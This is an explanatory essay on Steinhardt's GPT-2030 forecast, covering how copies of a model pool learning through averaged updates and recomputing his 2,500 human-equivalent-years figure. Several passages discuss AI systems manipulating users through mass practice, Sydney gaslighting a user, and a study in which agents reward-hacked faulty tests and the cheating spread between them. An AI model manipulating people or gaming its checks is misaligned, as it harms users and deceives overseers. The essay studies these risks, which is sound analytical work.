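# Parallel Learning by Copies of One AI Model, and Its Misuse to Manipulate People

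## The forecast and the argument behind it

In parallel learning, many running copies of one AI model gather experience at the same time and share it through common changes to the model. A person can pass on a skill only by teaching it, whereas a developer can in principle compute one change from the experience of all the copies and install it in each of them. The idea has drawn attention in AI safety partly because a model that talks with millions of users could gather experience of human behaviour faster than any person, and someone could use that experience to manipulate people.

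Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* on his blog on June 7, 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It describes GPT2030, a hypothetical large model with the properties he projected for 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at some tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics, and to think about five times as fast as a person. Its developer would have enough computing power to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. It would also learn from unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures and network traffic. Its copies would share what they learned, which would give it 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day. His guess for GPT-4 was 125 years a day.

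A human-equivalent year is the amount of text a model processes in a year at the speed of human thought, which Steinhardt takes as 380 words a minute. It measures only the quantity of text, not its quality. The 2,500 years come from a million copies each running for one day at that speed. Together they run for a million days, or about 2,740 years, which he rounds down.

*How much is 1.8 million years of work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the figure with the work of human groups. GPT2030 would do about a third as much as the world's PhD students, who together put in a little over 8,000 years of study a day, and more than ten times as much as the world's AI researchers, who together put in nearly 200 years of work a day. The essay assumes that people work eight hours a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year.

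Steinhardt reached his numbers by what he calls first-order forecasting. He argues that most people look at the best current system and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, which leads them to underestimate a fast-moving field. He instead measured the recent rate of improvement, extended the trend, and then adjusted for reasons it might slow down or speed up. In mathematics, for example, he noted that the model Minerva had reached 50% on a set of competition problems after a gain of more than 30 points in a year, and that the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2028 as its median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) records that AI systems reached that standard in 2025, three years earlier than the median forecast. This supports extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence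 for forecasts about manipulation, where no program can check an answer the way it checks a proof.

He presents the properties of GPT2030 as his median bet and says that they may be wrong. His ranges are wide, from half to 20 times human speed and from 400,000 to 10 million years of work. They cover only the middle half of the outcomes he considered, and he thinks they are probably still too narrow because he modelled only the main line of development. He gives no range for the 2,500 years of learning a day, although one of the two estimates behind that figure starts from the years of work.

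### How a model learns and how it runs

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and they determine what it does with any input.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. One token is about three-quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* Steinhardt's 380 words a minute therefore come to roughly 500 tokens a minute.

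Training is the process that sets the weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a cycle of two passes, repeated many times. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of examples and makes a prediction for each; a language model typically predicts the next token of a text. The difference between the prediction and the right answer is the loss. In the backward pass the training program works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one for each weight, is the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

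new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small multiplier that limits the size of each step. For example, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient entry of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.795. One step changes very little, but over a full training run the steps turn a network of random numbers into a working model.

Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises others. The developer then puts the system into use, a stage called deployment.

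A copy is one running instance of the model. When a million people use a chatbot at once, the developer's computers apply the same weights to a million different inputs. The copies' answers differ because their conversations differ and because the software usually picks words with some randomness.

Running a model does not by itself change its weights. A chatbot can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation because that text is still part of its input, but the conversation changes the weights only if the developer later trains on it. Google uses "dynamic model" for a model that its developer retrains frequently or even continuously. Steinhardt's forecast of rapid learning concerns a dynamic model that receives pooled updates. Each pooled update is a single change to the weights, computed from the experience of many copies and then applied to all of them.

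### What Steinhardt wrote about manipulation

The forecast ends with the effects of GPT2030 on society. In that section, Steinhardt discusses two kinds of misuse, hacking and manipulation, and gives manipulation a single paragraph.

He writes that if GPT2030 interacts with millions of users at once, it gains more experience of human interaction in an hour than a human does in a lifetime. One hour with a million users is a million hours of interaction, or 114 years. That conversion understates the gap, because it counts every hour of a human's life, including sleep, as experience of other people. Someone who spent four hours a day in conversation for 80 years would collect about 117,000 hours, less than an eighth of the million.

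Steinhardt argues that if the model "used these interactions to learn about manipulation", it could become far more skilled at it than humans. He compares the model to con artists, who are good at deceiving people because they have practiced on hundreds of victims. GPT2030 could have several orders of magnitude more practice. He concludes that such a model might excel at manipulating the individuals it talks to, and at swaying public opinion through the news articles it writes. He does not explain why skill gained in conversation, where the other person responds, would carry over to articles.

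He also sums up the danger as "persuasion/manipulation", but the difference between the two matters for weighing evidence. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. A model that wins people over with accurate facts is persuasive without being manipulative. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose.

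### The argument in seven premises

Steinhardt does not set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Written out, the path from copied weights to mass manipulation has seven premises:

1. Copies of a model can pool what they learn.
2. A developer can run about a million copies at human speed.
3. A pooled update can use the experience of that many copies with little loss.
4. Experience in such quantity becomes skill.
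5. Someone will train deployed models on their users' interactions in this way.
6. Practice on people yields skill at manipulating them.
7. Someone would misuse that skill.

He argues for the first three premises. Pooling is possible, he says, because copies with identical weights can all apply the same update, an argument he credits to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He estimates the million copies in two separate ways, one based on the computing power a developer needs for training and the other on the number of people who might use the model. He supports the third premise only briefly, saying that developers already train on batches of millions and that earlier research predicts little waste below a certain batch size. These three premises are enough to produce the figure of 2,500 years a day, but they don't establish how much the model would gain from that time.

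The fourth premise is closer to an assertion. Steinhardt writes that parallel learning may be among the most important advantages models have, because it means they can "rapidly learn any missing skills". He is more careful elsewhere in the forecast, where he says GPT2030 would fail at some tasks that people find easy and master others that people find hard, and warns against picturing it as a sped-up human. If so, a year of its experience may not be worth a year of a person's, and it could be worth much less for some skills than for others.

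Steinhardt gives hardly any argument for the fifth premise. His example, that ChatGPT *could* learn something from each interaction and send the result to a central server, describes a technical possibility. He does not address the commercial and practical question of whether a company would want to change its product every hour based on what its users typed.

The sixth premise rests on the example of the con artists. Steinhardt lists three features of the tasks that GPT2030 would affect most: the model is relatively strong at the skills involved, any outside data is quick to collect, and the work either splits into reliable subtasks or comes with clear, automatic feedback. He checks mathematics and hacking against this list but not manipulation, which leaves a gap in the forecast. It is easy to tell whether a hacking attack succeeded, and a con artist knows whether the victim handed over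 the money. Conversations are quick to collect, but it is far less obvious how a chatbot's training program would detect that a user had come to believe something false.

Steinhardt's follow-up essay later that year, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), comes closer to describing a mechanism. It presents four imagined catastrophes, and in one of them models become very persuasive by honing their messages on millions of users in parallel. He mentions two methods they could use, A/B testing and PPO. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a message to different groups and keeps the version that works better. PPO is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both need a measurable result, such as a purchase or a click, and companies have plenty of those. For each of the four scenarios, he estimates a 3% to 20% chance that something like it is possible.

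The follow-up is also bolder than the original. In June, he left persuasion off his list of specific superhuman capabilities and mentioned it only conditionally, under misuse. He now lists superhuman persuasion among the capabilities he had already justified as plausible by 2030, and calls them roughly his median estimate. He gives no new evidence for dropping the condition, so the June wording is more defensible.

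A model could also learn to manipulate people without practising on users. *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (Steinhardt, 2023) discusses Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released early that year. Sydney insisted to a user that the year was 2022 when it was 2023, and resorted to gaslighting. Steinhardt suggests that it may have picked up such tactics from examples in its pre-training data. If he is right, a model can acquire some manipulative behaviour from ordinary text, without pooled learning from live conversations. Manipulation by AI would then remain a concern even if the fifth premise were false, but the argument would no longer support the more specific claim that thousands of years' worth of practice each day will carry models far beyond human skill.

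The June forecast does not identify a culprit for the seventh premise. The essay that discusses Sydney, published at the end of October, suggests that governments could use persuasive AI to control their citizens, as some already use AI for surveillance. Steinhardt adds that misuse of AI is hard to prevent because the technology has so many uses that nobody can list the harmful ones in advance, and because it is digital, which makes it easy to spread and makes misuse difficult to trace. He grants that AI can also help defenders, for instance by keeping users better informed. He keeps this part of the essay short because, he explains, misuse is not his area of expertise.

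## How copies with identical weights share what they learn

The first premise of the argument is that copies of a model can pool what they learn. Developers already do this when they train a large model. A single processor would take far too long to get through the training data, so developers load the same weights onto thousands of processors, give each one different data, and combine the results after every step. Engineers call this data parallelism. In Steinhardt's ChatGPT example, the data would instead come from millions of conversations, and the central server would average the resulting gradients.

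A developer could store the copies' conversations with users, train on them with other machines and then send the new weights to the copies. The mathematics is the same as when the copies compute the gradients themselves. The company behind the coding tool Cursor already trains on its users' interactions in much the same way.

### One pooled update, step by step

A pooled update has five steps:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
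2. Each copy processes different data and makes its predictions.
3. Each copy computes a gradient from its own errors, but does not yet change its weights.
4. A server averages the gradients, entry by entry.
5. The server uses the average to change the weights, and every copy receives the same new weights.

With N copies, whose gradients are g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_N, the rule is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

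For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts the total of a café bill by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of teas by the other, then adding the results. Coffee costs $5 and tea $2, but both weights start at 1. Three copies of the model each process one bill. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient entry for each weight is the error (the prediction minus the true total) times the number of drinks that weight multiplies.

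| Copy | Bill | Prediction before | Gradient (coffee, tea) | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one coffee, $5 | $1.00 | (−4, 0) | $1.30 |
| B | one tea, $2 | $1.00 | (0, −1) | $1.20 |
| C | one of each, $7 | $2.00 | (−5, −5) | $2.50 |

The average of the three gradients is (−3, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the coffee weight rises from 1 to 1.3 and the tea weight from 1 to 1.2. All three copies receive these weights, and all three predictions improve. Copy A has never processed a bill with tea on it, but its estimate of the price of tea is now closer to the true price. After 100 updates on the same three bills, the weights are about 4.95 and 2.05.

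The gradient of an average loss equals the average of the separate gradients, so the three copies end up with exactly the weights that one machine would have reached by processing the three bills as a single batch. Pooling a million conversations is likewise equivalent to training on them as one batch, and it has the same drawback that beyond a certain batch size, extra examples add little to an update.

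### How copies can learn and stay identical

This part of the forecast has puzzled some readers, who wonder how copies with identical weights can have anything to share. If one copy has learned something, its weights should now differ from those of the others.

The copies' weights stay identical even though their data and gradients differ. A gradient is only a proposed change, and the training program stores it separately from the weights. While copy A computes its gradient of (−4, 0), its weights are still 1 and 1, the same as in copies B and C. The weights change only in the last step, by the same amount in every copy.

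Copies can also change their own weights separately and then combine them. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Steinhardt credits with the argument for pooling, describes this method in a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The copies begin with the same weights, each does "a tiny bit of learning", and then they share their weights again. In the café example, copy A would move to (1.4, 1.0), copy B to (1.0, 1.1) and copy C to (1.5, 1.5). Their average is (1.3, 1.2), the same result as before.

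That match is exact only for a single step of this simple rule. If each copy took several steps on its own, it would compute its later gradients from weights the other copies do not have, and averaging would only approximate training on all the data together.

Steinhardt also mentions the cruder method of training one copy and installing its weights in all the others. This is quick, but it erases anything they have learned in the meantime.

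### When copies drift apart

Averaging becomes less reliable the longer copies train separately. For example, a different model with two weights multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by the other. The right output is four times the input, so weights of (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both solve the task perfectly. If two copies have drifted to these two solutions and a developer averages their weights, the merged model has weights of (0, 0) and outputs zero for every input.

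The failure happens because weights depend on each other. A weight of 2 is right only if the other weight is also 2. Large networks have billions of weights that depend on each other in more complicated ways, and many arrangements of them produce the same skill. The average of two good arrangements may not work at all. Synchronised copies avoid this problem because they all compute their gradients from the same weights and then take one small step, which stays close enough to those weights for the gradients to be reliable.

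Copies can be merged with little harm when the differences between them are small. Some large training runs save time by not waiting for the slowest processors, and training still works even though some of the gradients are slightly out of date. Copies that start from the same model and train separately for a short time are often similar enough that their weights can be averaged. There is much less reason to expect averaging to work after one copy has spent six months learning at a law firm and another has spent six months at a hospital.

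*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, discusses continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release and retains what it learns. Patel draws a similar distinction between updating one user's weights and pooling many users' separately updated weights into the main model, which he says may be harder. He expects developers to solve the pooling problem eventually but doesn't say how. Steinhardt's forecast doesn't depend on a solution, because the copies in it receive every update together.

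Keeping the copies synchronised, however, means they all have to remain generalists. A model of a given size that trains only on genetic sequences will probably predict them better than one that also has to learn programming. A developer with a million copies might therefore prefer to specialise some of them, but once their weights differ, a change computed for one version may not help another and could make it worse. All million copies in the forecast can learn together only if the developer doesn't specialise them in this way.

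### Hinton's argument

Hinton's argument grew out of a failed project in his last years at Google to run large language models on analog hardware. Such hardware might use about 30 watts, as the brain does, while digital computers use something like a megawatt. But each piece of analog hardware is slightly different, and a learning process that exploits those differences produces weights that are useless on any other piece. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a computer mortal because its knowledge dies with the hardware.

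The connection strengths from one person's brain would be no use in another's, because the neurons differ. People therefore have to teach indirectly. One person produces sentences, and the other adjusts their own connections so that they would have said the same thing. Digital computers use far more energy than brains, but they can run exactly the same model on different machines, so a change to the weights on one machine has the same effect when copied to the others.

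Hinton often expresses the advantage in bits. In a podcast remark transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A 100-character sentence takes 800 bits to store as plain text, so a trillion bits could store 1.25 billion such sentences.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the number of bits that copies transmit is a poor measure of how much they have learned. The gradient of a model with a trillion weights contains a trillion numbers whether the model has processed one sentence or a whole library. Every copy already has the current weights, and the gradient is computed from those weights and the data, so it gives the other copies no more information than the data would. An hour of text at 380 words a minute is about 23,000 words,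 or roughly a million bits, which is about a millionth of what the copy would transmit. The copy could instead send the transcript and any reward the conversation earned, and another copy could compute the same gradient from them.

Pooling spares each copy from having to process all the experience itself. A person who wanted the benefit of a million hours of conversation would have to read a million hours of transcripts, but the copies can divide the transcripts among themselves and each receive the result of all that work. This is still an enormous advantage over human teaching, and it is enough to support the first premise, but it only increases the amount of experience a model can get through. How much the model learns from each conversation depends on what the conversation contains and how well the training extracts it.

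Hinton also argues that this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. That seems right for factual knowledge, since no single processor could have worked through their training data in a reasonable time. The chatbots are weaker evidence about skills that depend on practice, because they got most of their knowledge from text people had already written.

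He sometimes goes further, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." In a pooled update this is true only in a weak sense, because averaging dilutes whatever is rare. Suppose that a million copies of the café model took part in an update and only copy B had a bill with tea on it. The model's price for tea would rise by a ten-millionth of a dollar. Every copy would receive this change, but it would be too small for any of them to price tea correctly. A developer can compensate by training on rare examples repeatedly or giving them more weight, but needs some way to tell which ones matter.

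Dilution would almost erase what one copy had learned about one user. A persuasive tactic that works on many users would survive the averaging because it would turn up in many conversations.

### Other ways to pass on what a copy has learned

Copies can also pass experience to one another without pooling updates. These other methods often use fewer resources, and some work between models with different weights, but none combines the experience of many copies into one lasting change to a shared model.

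Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, so the imitating model can learn only what appears in those outputs. Its advantage is that the two models can have different weights and even different sizes. Steinhardt suggests that developers could use it to make specialised models that run faster and cost less. Hinton also uses the word "distillation" for human teaching, which he considers a very inefficient way to communicate knowledge.

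A developer can also leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of add-on weights for one customer, commonly a low-rank adapter. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, the adapter might consist of two thin grids of 80,000 numbers each. The software multiplies these together and adds the resulting full-sized grid of adjustments to the original weights. The developer has to train and store only 160,000 numbers, less than 0.2% of the original.

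Add-ons are attractive because running separate full-sized weights for each customer is expensive. Computers process many users' text together, which is efficient only if the users share the same weights. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 streams of text running at once to use its hardware well, and one person with private weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per word. Customers with add-ons can still share the main weights. But what an add-on learns stays with that customer unless the developer finds a way to merge it with the others, which again raises the problem of averaging separately trained weights.

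### Notes and long contexts

The simplest way for copies to share experience is to write it down. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, can save notes in a file for later copies to read without changing any weights.

Patel doubts that notes can replace learning in the weights. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time and then writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. That student reads the notes, tries to play, and adds more for the one after. Patel argues that no matter how many students contribute, their notes could never let the next one play well at the first attempt, and that a player's brain has to learn from the experience of playing. He thinks the same is true of many skills that AI models would need to do whole jobs.

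The saxophone example may not apply to most office work. Playing an instrument is a physical skill, which is hard to describe in text, whereas much of what a new employee must learn is rules, facts and warnings. The students are also complete beginners, while a language model already has a wide range of skills from its training and often only needs to be told which to use. A model can also read far more notes before each task than a person could. Steinhardt noted in 2023 that some models could take in more than 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) at once, and that this amount was still growing.

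Some experimental evidence suggests that keeping notes helps. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents with fixed weights attempt 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. After each attempt, the agent recorded a lesson in a shared memory, which it could search during later attempts. The comparison agents could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but kept no notes. With the model Mistral Large, the note-taking agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the agent without notes when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. On a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, these corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

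The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. A bigger limitation is that the agents repeated the same tasks, so an agent that had received a correction could succeed by finding the right note and following it, without learning a general skill. Even so, Mistral Large with corrections solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without notes, and it kept failing the other 62 after it had received the right actions. If Patel's argument is right, we would expect some failures of this kind, although poor searching or badly written notes could also explain them.

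Unlike pooled updates, notes also helped models with different weights learn from each other. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from reading Claude's notes, and Claude gained about 7 from Mistral's. Together with the results on corrections, these gains suggest that notes are a good way to share solutions and rules. It is much less clear that notes could convey a con artist's feel for other people, which, like playing the saxophone, comes from practice.

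### Agents that copy one another

Behaviour can also spread between agents when one sees what another has done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with instructions not to cheat.

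When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also put one cheating agent in each network of 256 and did not label any submission as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

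This apparent shared learning depends on what is in each agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The experience never changed the weights, so most of its effect ended with the conversation.

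A pooled update could make such an effect permanent. If a developer trained on the agents' transcripts and rewarded the submissions that had passed, the cheating could become part of the weights and reach every copy, including those that had never encountered it. Vaid did not test this and calls the lasting effect of accepted cheats in training data an open problem. Patel raises a related concern that when a model learns from many users at once, some of them could deliberately plant harmful behaviour in the main model.

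## The arithmetic behind 2,500 human-equivalent years a day

How much learning the copies can pool depends on how many a developer can run. Steinhardt estimates that number in two ways, both by counting tokens. A copy running at human speed processes 500 tokens a minute, or 720,000 a day, so a million copies process 720 billion tokens a day. Any system that processes that much text would reach 2,740 human-equivalent years a day, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500.

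### The estimate from hardware

Training a model means running a great many copies of it at once, and whoever trained it still has the machines afterwards. Steinhardt therefore asks how much text those machines could process if they only ran the model. He starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a forward pass on one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹:

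3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

A year at 500 tokens a minute is about 263 million tokens, so 900 billion tokens come to roughly 3,400 years of work.

He first projects the size of training runs in 2030. One study of more than 500 models projected 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and forecasters on Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷. He settles on 10²⁸, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's total. The years of work grow much more slowly, because a bigger model also takes more computing power to run. The Chinchilla scaling law, based on experiments at DeepMind, is a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Under this rule, both should grow with the square root of the total computing power. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which raises 3,400 years to around 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been under this rule, given the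 computing power used to train it, and correcting for that gives 2.5 million years.

He then lowers the figure because developers may run short of good text. He guesses that the years of work will grow 100-fold rather than 180-fold, with a range from 12-fold to 200-fold. This gives him an estimate of 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. However, 3,400 × 4 × 100 is about 1.4 million, and he does not explain the difference. The discrepancy is small compared with his range, whose top is 25 times its bottom.

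He uses an estimate that training runs last less than 1.2 years. Machines that can do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 1.1 million if we start from 1.4 million years. A shorter training run would imply more machines and therefore more copies. His range for the years of work implies about 900 to 23,000 years of learning a day.

Other forecasters have made larger estimates. Steinhardt mentions Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, both then researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and guesses that they differ from him mainly over the shortage of text, though that may not be the main reason in Cotra's case. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, following her work, estimated that the computing power needed to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies for a year. This is 55 times Steinhardt's figure, but it is based on a training run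 of 10³⁰ operations, a hundred times larger than his. By the square-root rule, the larger run alone accounts for a factor of ten.

In an interview quoted in the essay *Counting AGIs*, Davidson predicted 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 500 words a second each. That would be about 216,000 human-equivalent years a day, but it depends on large gains in software efficiency as well as more chips.

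### The estimate from users

A company that answers a million people at once must be able to run a million copies. Steinhardt uses this to check the hardware estimate. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text at human thinking speed, for a total of 50,000 person-days of text a day. That works out to five and a half minutes, or about 2,100 words, per user. He thought 20-fold growth, to 250 million people a day, was fairly plausible because Facebook already had 2 billion daily users. ChatGPT would then produce a million person-days of text every day.

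The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it seems, because he gives no calculation for the factor of 20, and a factor of 5 or 50 would have been about as easy to defend in 2023.

His figure for GPT-4, 125 years a day, is a twentieth of 2,500, so it probably comes from the same 50,000 person-days, though GPT-4 came out in March and ChatGPT's January users were not yet using it. The hardware method gives a higher figure of about 300 years of learning a day, because the 130,000 years of work he credits to GPT-4 equal 108,000 copies running for 1.2 years. The projected growth from GPT-4 to GPT2030 is therefore 20-fold by his figures and 14-fold by the hardware method. For GPT-3 he says only that the figure was probably under 100 years a day, and the hardware method puts it below 8.

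### What a human-equivalent year counts

Human-equivalent years make the forecast easy to picture, but several of the choices behind the unit are arbitrary. For example, it assumes that a person thinks round the clock all year. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 12,000 years to match the 24 million hours that a million copies run in a day, so in this respect 2,500 is an understatement.

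The speed of 380 words a minute comes from research on inner speech, and it counts the condensed flashes of words in which people think. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt prefers the lower number because it is close to the speeds at which people read (about 300) and listen (about 400). A model, however, writes in full sentences. A million copies would gain only about 250 years a day if measured against 4,200 words a minute, and 6,500 if measured against the speed of ordinary talking, 160 words a minute.

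The estimate changes again when it accounts for how many tokens a model needs to do a given job. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, compared with 30,000 for an hour of human thought by Steinhardt's measure. Counted by finished tasks, the same output equals between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For some jobs the correction would raise the estimate, since GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer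 tokens than a person's thinking would take.

A more serious problem for the argument about manipulation is that the unit counts words produced as experience gained. A copy writes a paragraph using weights it already has, so it can learn something new about people only from what happens next, such as the user's reply. Yet the estimate from users counts only the text that the model writes. If someone types 50 words and receives 300, the estimate includes only the 300.

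### The cost of training on every token

The hardware estimate also leaves out the extra computation that learning requires. It divides the available computing power by the amount needed for a forward pass, but training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. The computing power that could run GPT-3 on 900 billion tokens could therefore train it on only about 300 billion.

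Suppose that a developer wants to learn from everything its copies process. Each token costs one unit of computing to process the first time and three more to train on, four in all. Hardware that could run 1.5 million copies can then support

1,500,000 ÷ 4 = 375,000 copies

and these gain 375,000 days of experience a day, or about 1,000 years. The calculation assumes that the developer trains on each token once, that the chips are equally efficient at running and training, and that nothing else uses them. If the software could reuse the forward pass it had already made, the cost would fall to three units and the result would rise to about 1,400 years.

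Developers often discard much of what a model writes and train on the rest. Elsewhere in his forecast, Steinhardt considers a method in which a model makes 32 attempts at each problem and trains on five of them. He estimates that this requires 8.4 forward passes for each attempt used in training. At that rate, the hardware would yield about 490 years of usable experience a day.

Writing also uses chips less efficiently than one would expect from counting operations. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and a record of the preceding text from memory. This transfer usually takes longer than the arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In its earlier estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their nominal capacity.

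These corrections lower the figure, but a developer can offset them by buying more hardware than it used for training. Steinhardt thought that an organisation with strong reasons might run ten times as many copies, which would more than make up for the computing used to train on every token. The organisation would still have to give up other uses of the chips. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was "supply constrained" while its traffic was growing quickly. A company in that position could instead sell customers the three-quarters of its computing that goes to training in the example above.

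### The estimates with 2026 figures

Several of the inputs from 2023 are now out of date. GPT-4 wrote at about human thinking speed in April 2023, and Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be five times as fast. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was producing 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60. These speeds are 3.6 to 7.2 times his figure for human thinking speed. Higher speed alone does not raise the daily total, because one copy at five times human speed does the same work as five copies at human speed. Steinhardt estimates that going from 5 to 125 times human speed would cut total output to a fifth, from 2,740 years a day to about 550.

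ChatGPT has probably passed the 250 million daily users he imagined for 2030. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 news item in Chinese that cites Bloomberg. That amounts to more than 250 million users a day if the average weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one and a half days a week.

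Message counts support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025, extrapolating from 2.6 billion a day that June. To reach 720 billion tokens a day, those messages would need to average only 180 tokens, or 135 words.

Google publishes figures for how many tokens its models process. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's interfaces for businesses and developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products by May. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second.

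These totals very likely include both the tokens that models read and those they write, and Google does not publish the split. For the ratio of tokens read to tokens written, Epoch AI uses 8 to 1 for general use, 25 to 1 for typical coding agents and 128 to 1 for agents working with very long inputs. The table below applies these ratios to Google's traffic and converts the results into a number of copies, at 500 tokens a minute each.

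| Traffic | Tokens a minute | Copies at human speed | Human-equivalent years a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2030, as forecast | 0.5 billion | 1 million | 2,740 |
| Google's developer interfaces, read and written | 32 billion | 64 million | 175,000 |
| The same, written only, at 8 to 1 | 3.6 billion | 7.1 million | 19,500 |
| The same, written only, at 25 to 1 | 1.2 billion | 2.5 million | 6,700 |
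| The same, written only, at 128 to 1 | 0.25 billion | 0.5 million | 1,400 |
| All Google products, written only, at 8 to 1 | 7.8 billion | 16 million | 43,000 |
| GPT-5 in 2025, tokens generated | 13 billion | 26 million | 72,000 |

In most of these rows, the volume of text passed the 2030 forecast several years early. It falls short only if nearly all developer traffic comes from agents with very long inputs. But these figures measure years of text processed, which would be years of learning only if the companies trained on all of it.

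The traffic is also spread over several models, which cannot share a pooled update because their weights differ. Google's total covers all its models, including the small, cheap ones that Pichai describes as especially popular. Since October 9, people with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, as Rijo notes, so they are not talking to Google's strongest model.

The Nvidia chips already in use could run a million copies of one large model many times over. Epoch AI calculated how fast two recent types, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Together they could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the input. A million copies working at human speed would need 8.3 million tokens a second, less than 2% of the lowest figure. No single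 company owns all those chips, but capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, so the number of copies is no longer the doubtful part of the forecast.

Token totals are a much poorer guide to how much a model could learn about people. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such numbers mostly reflect computing effort and grow faster than actual use. One reason is that in an ordinary conversation, the model reads everything said so far before each reply. Suppose a user types 50 tokens and the model replies with 250, in each of ten exchanges. The conversation is 3,000 tokens long, but the model has read 14,000 tokens and written 2,500. The user's own words make up 500 of the 16,500 tokens processed, or 3%.

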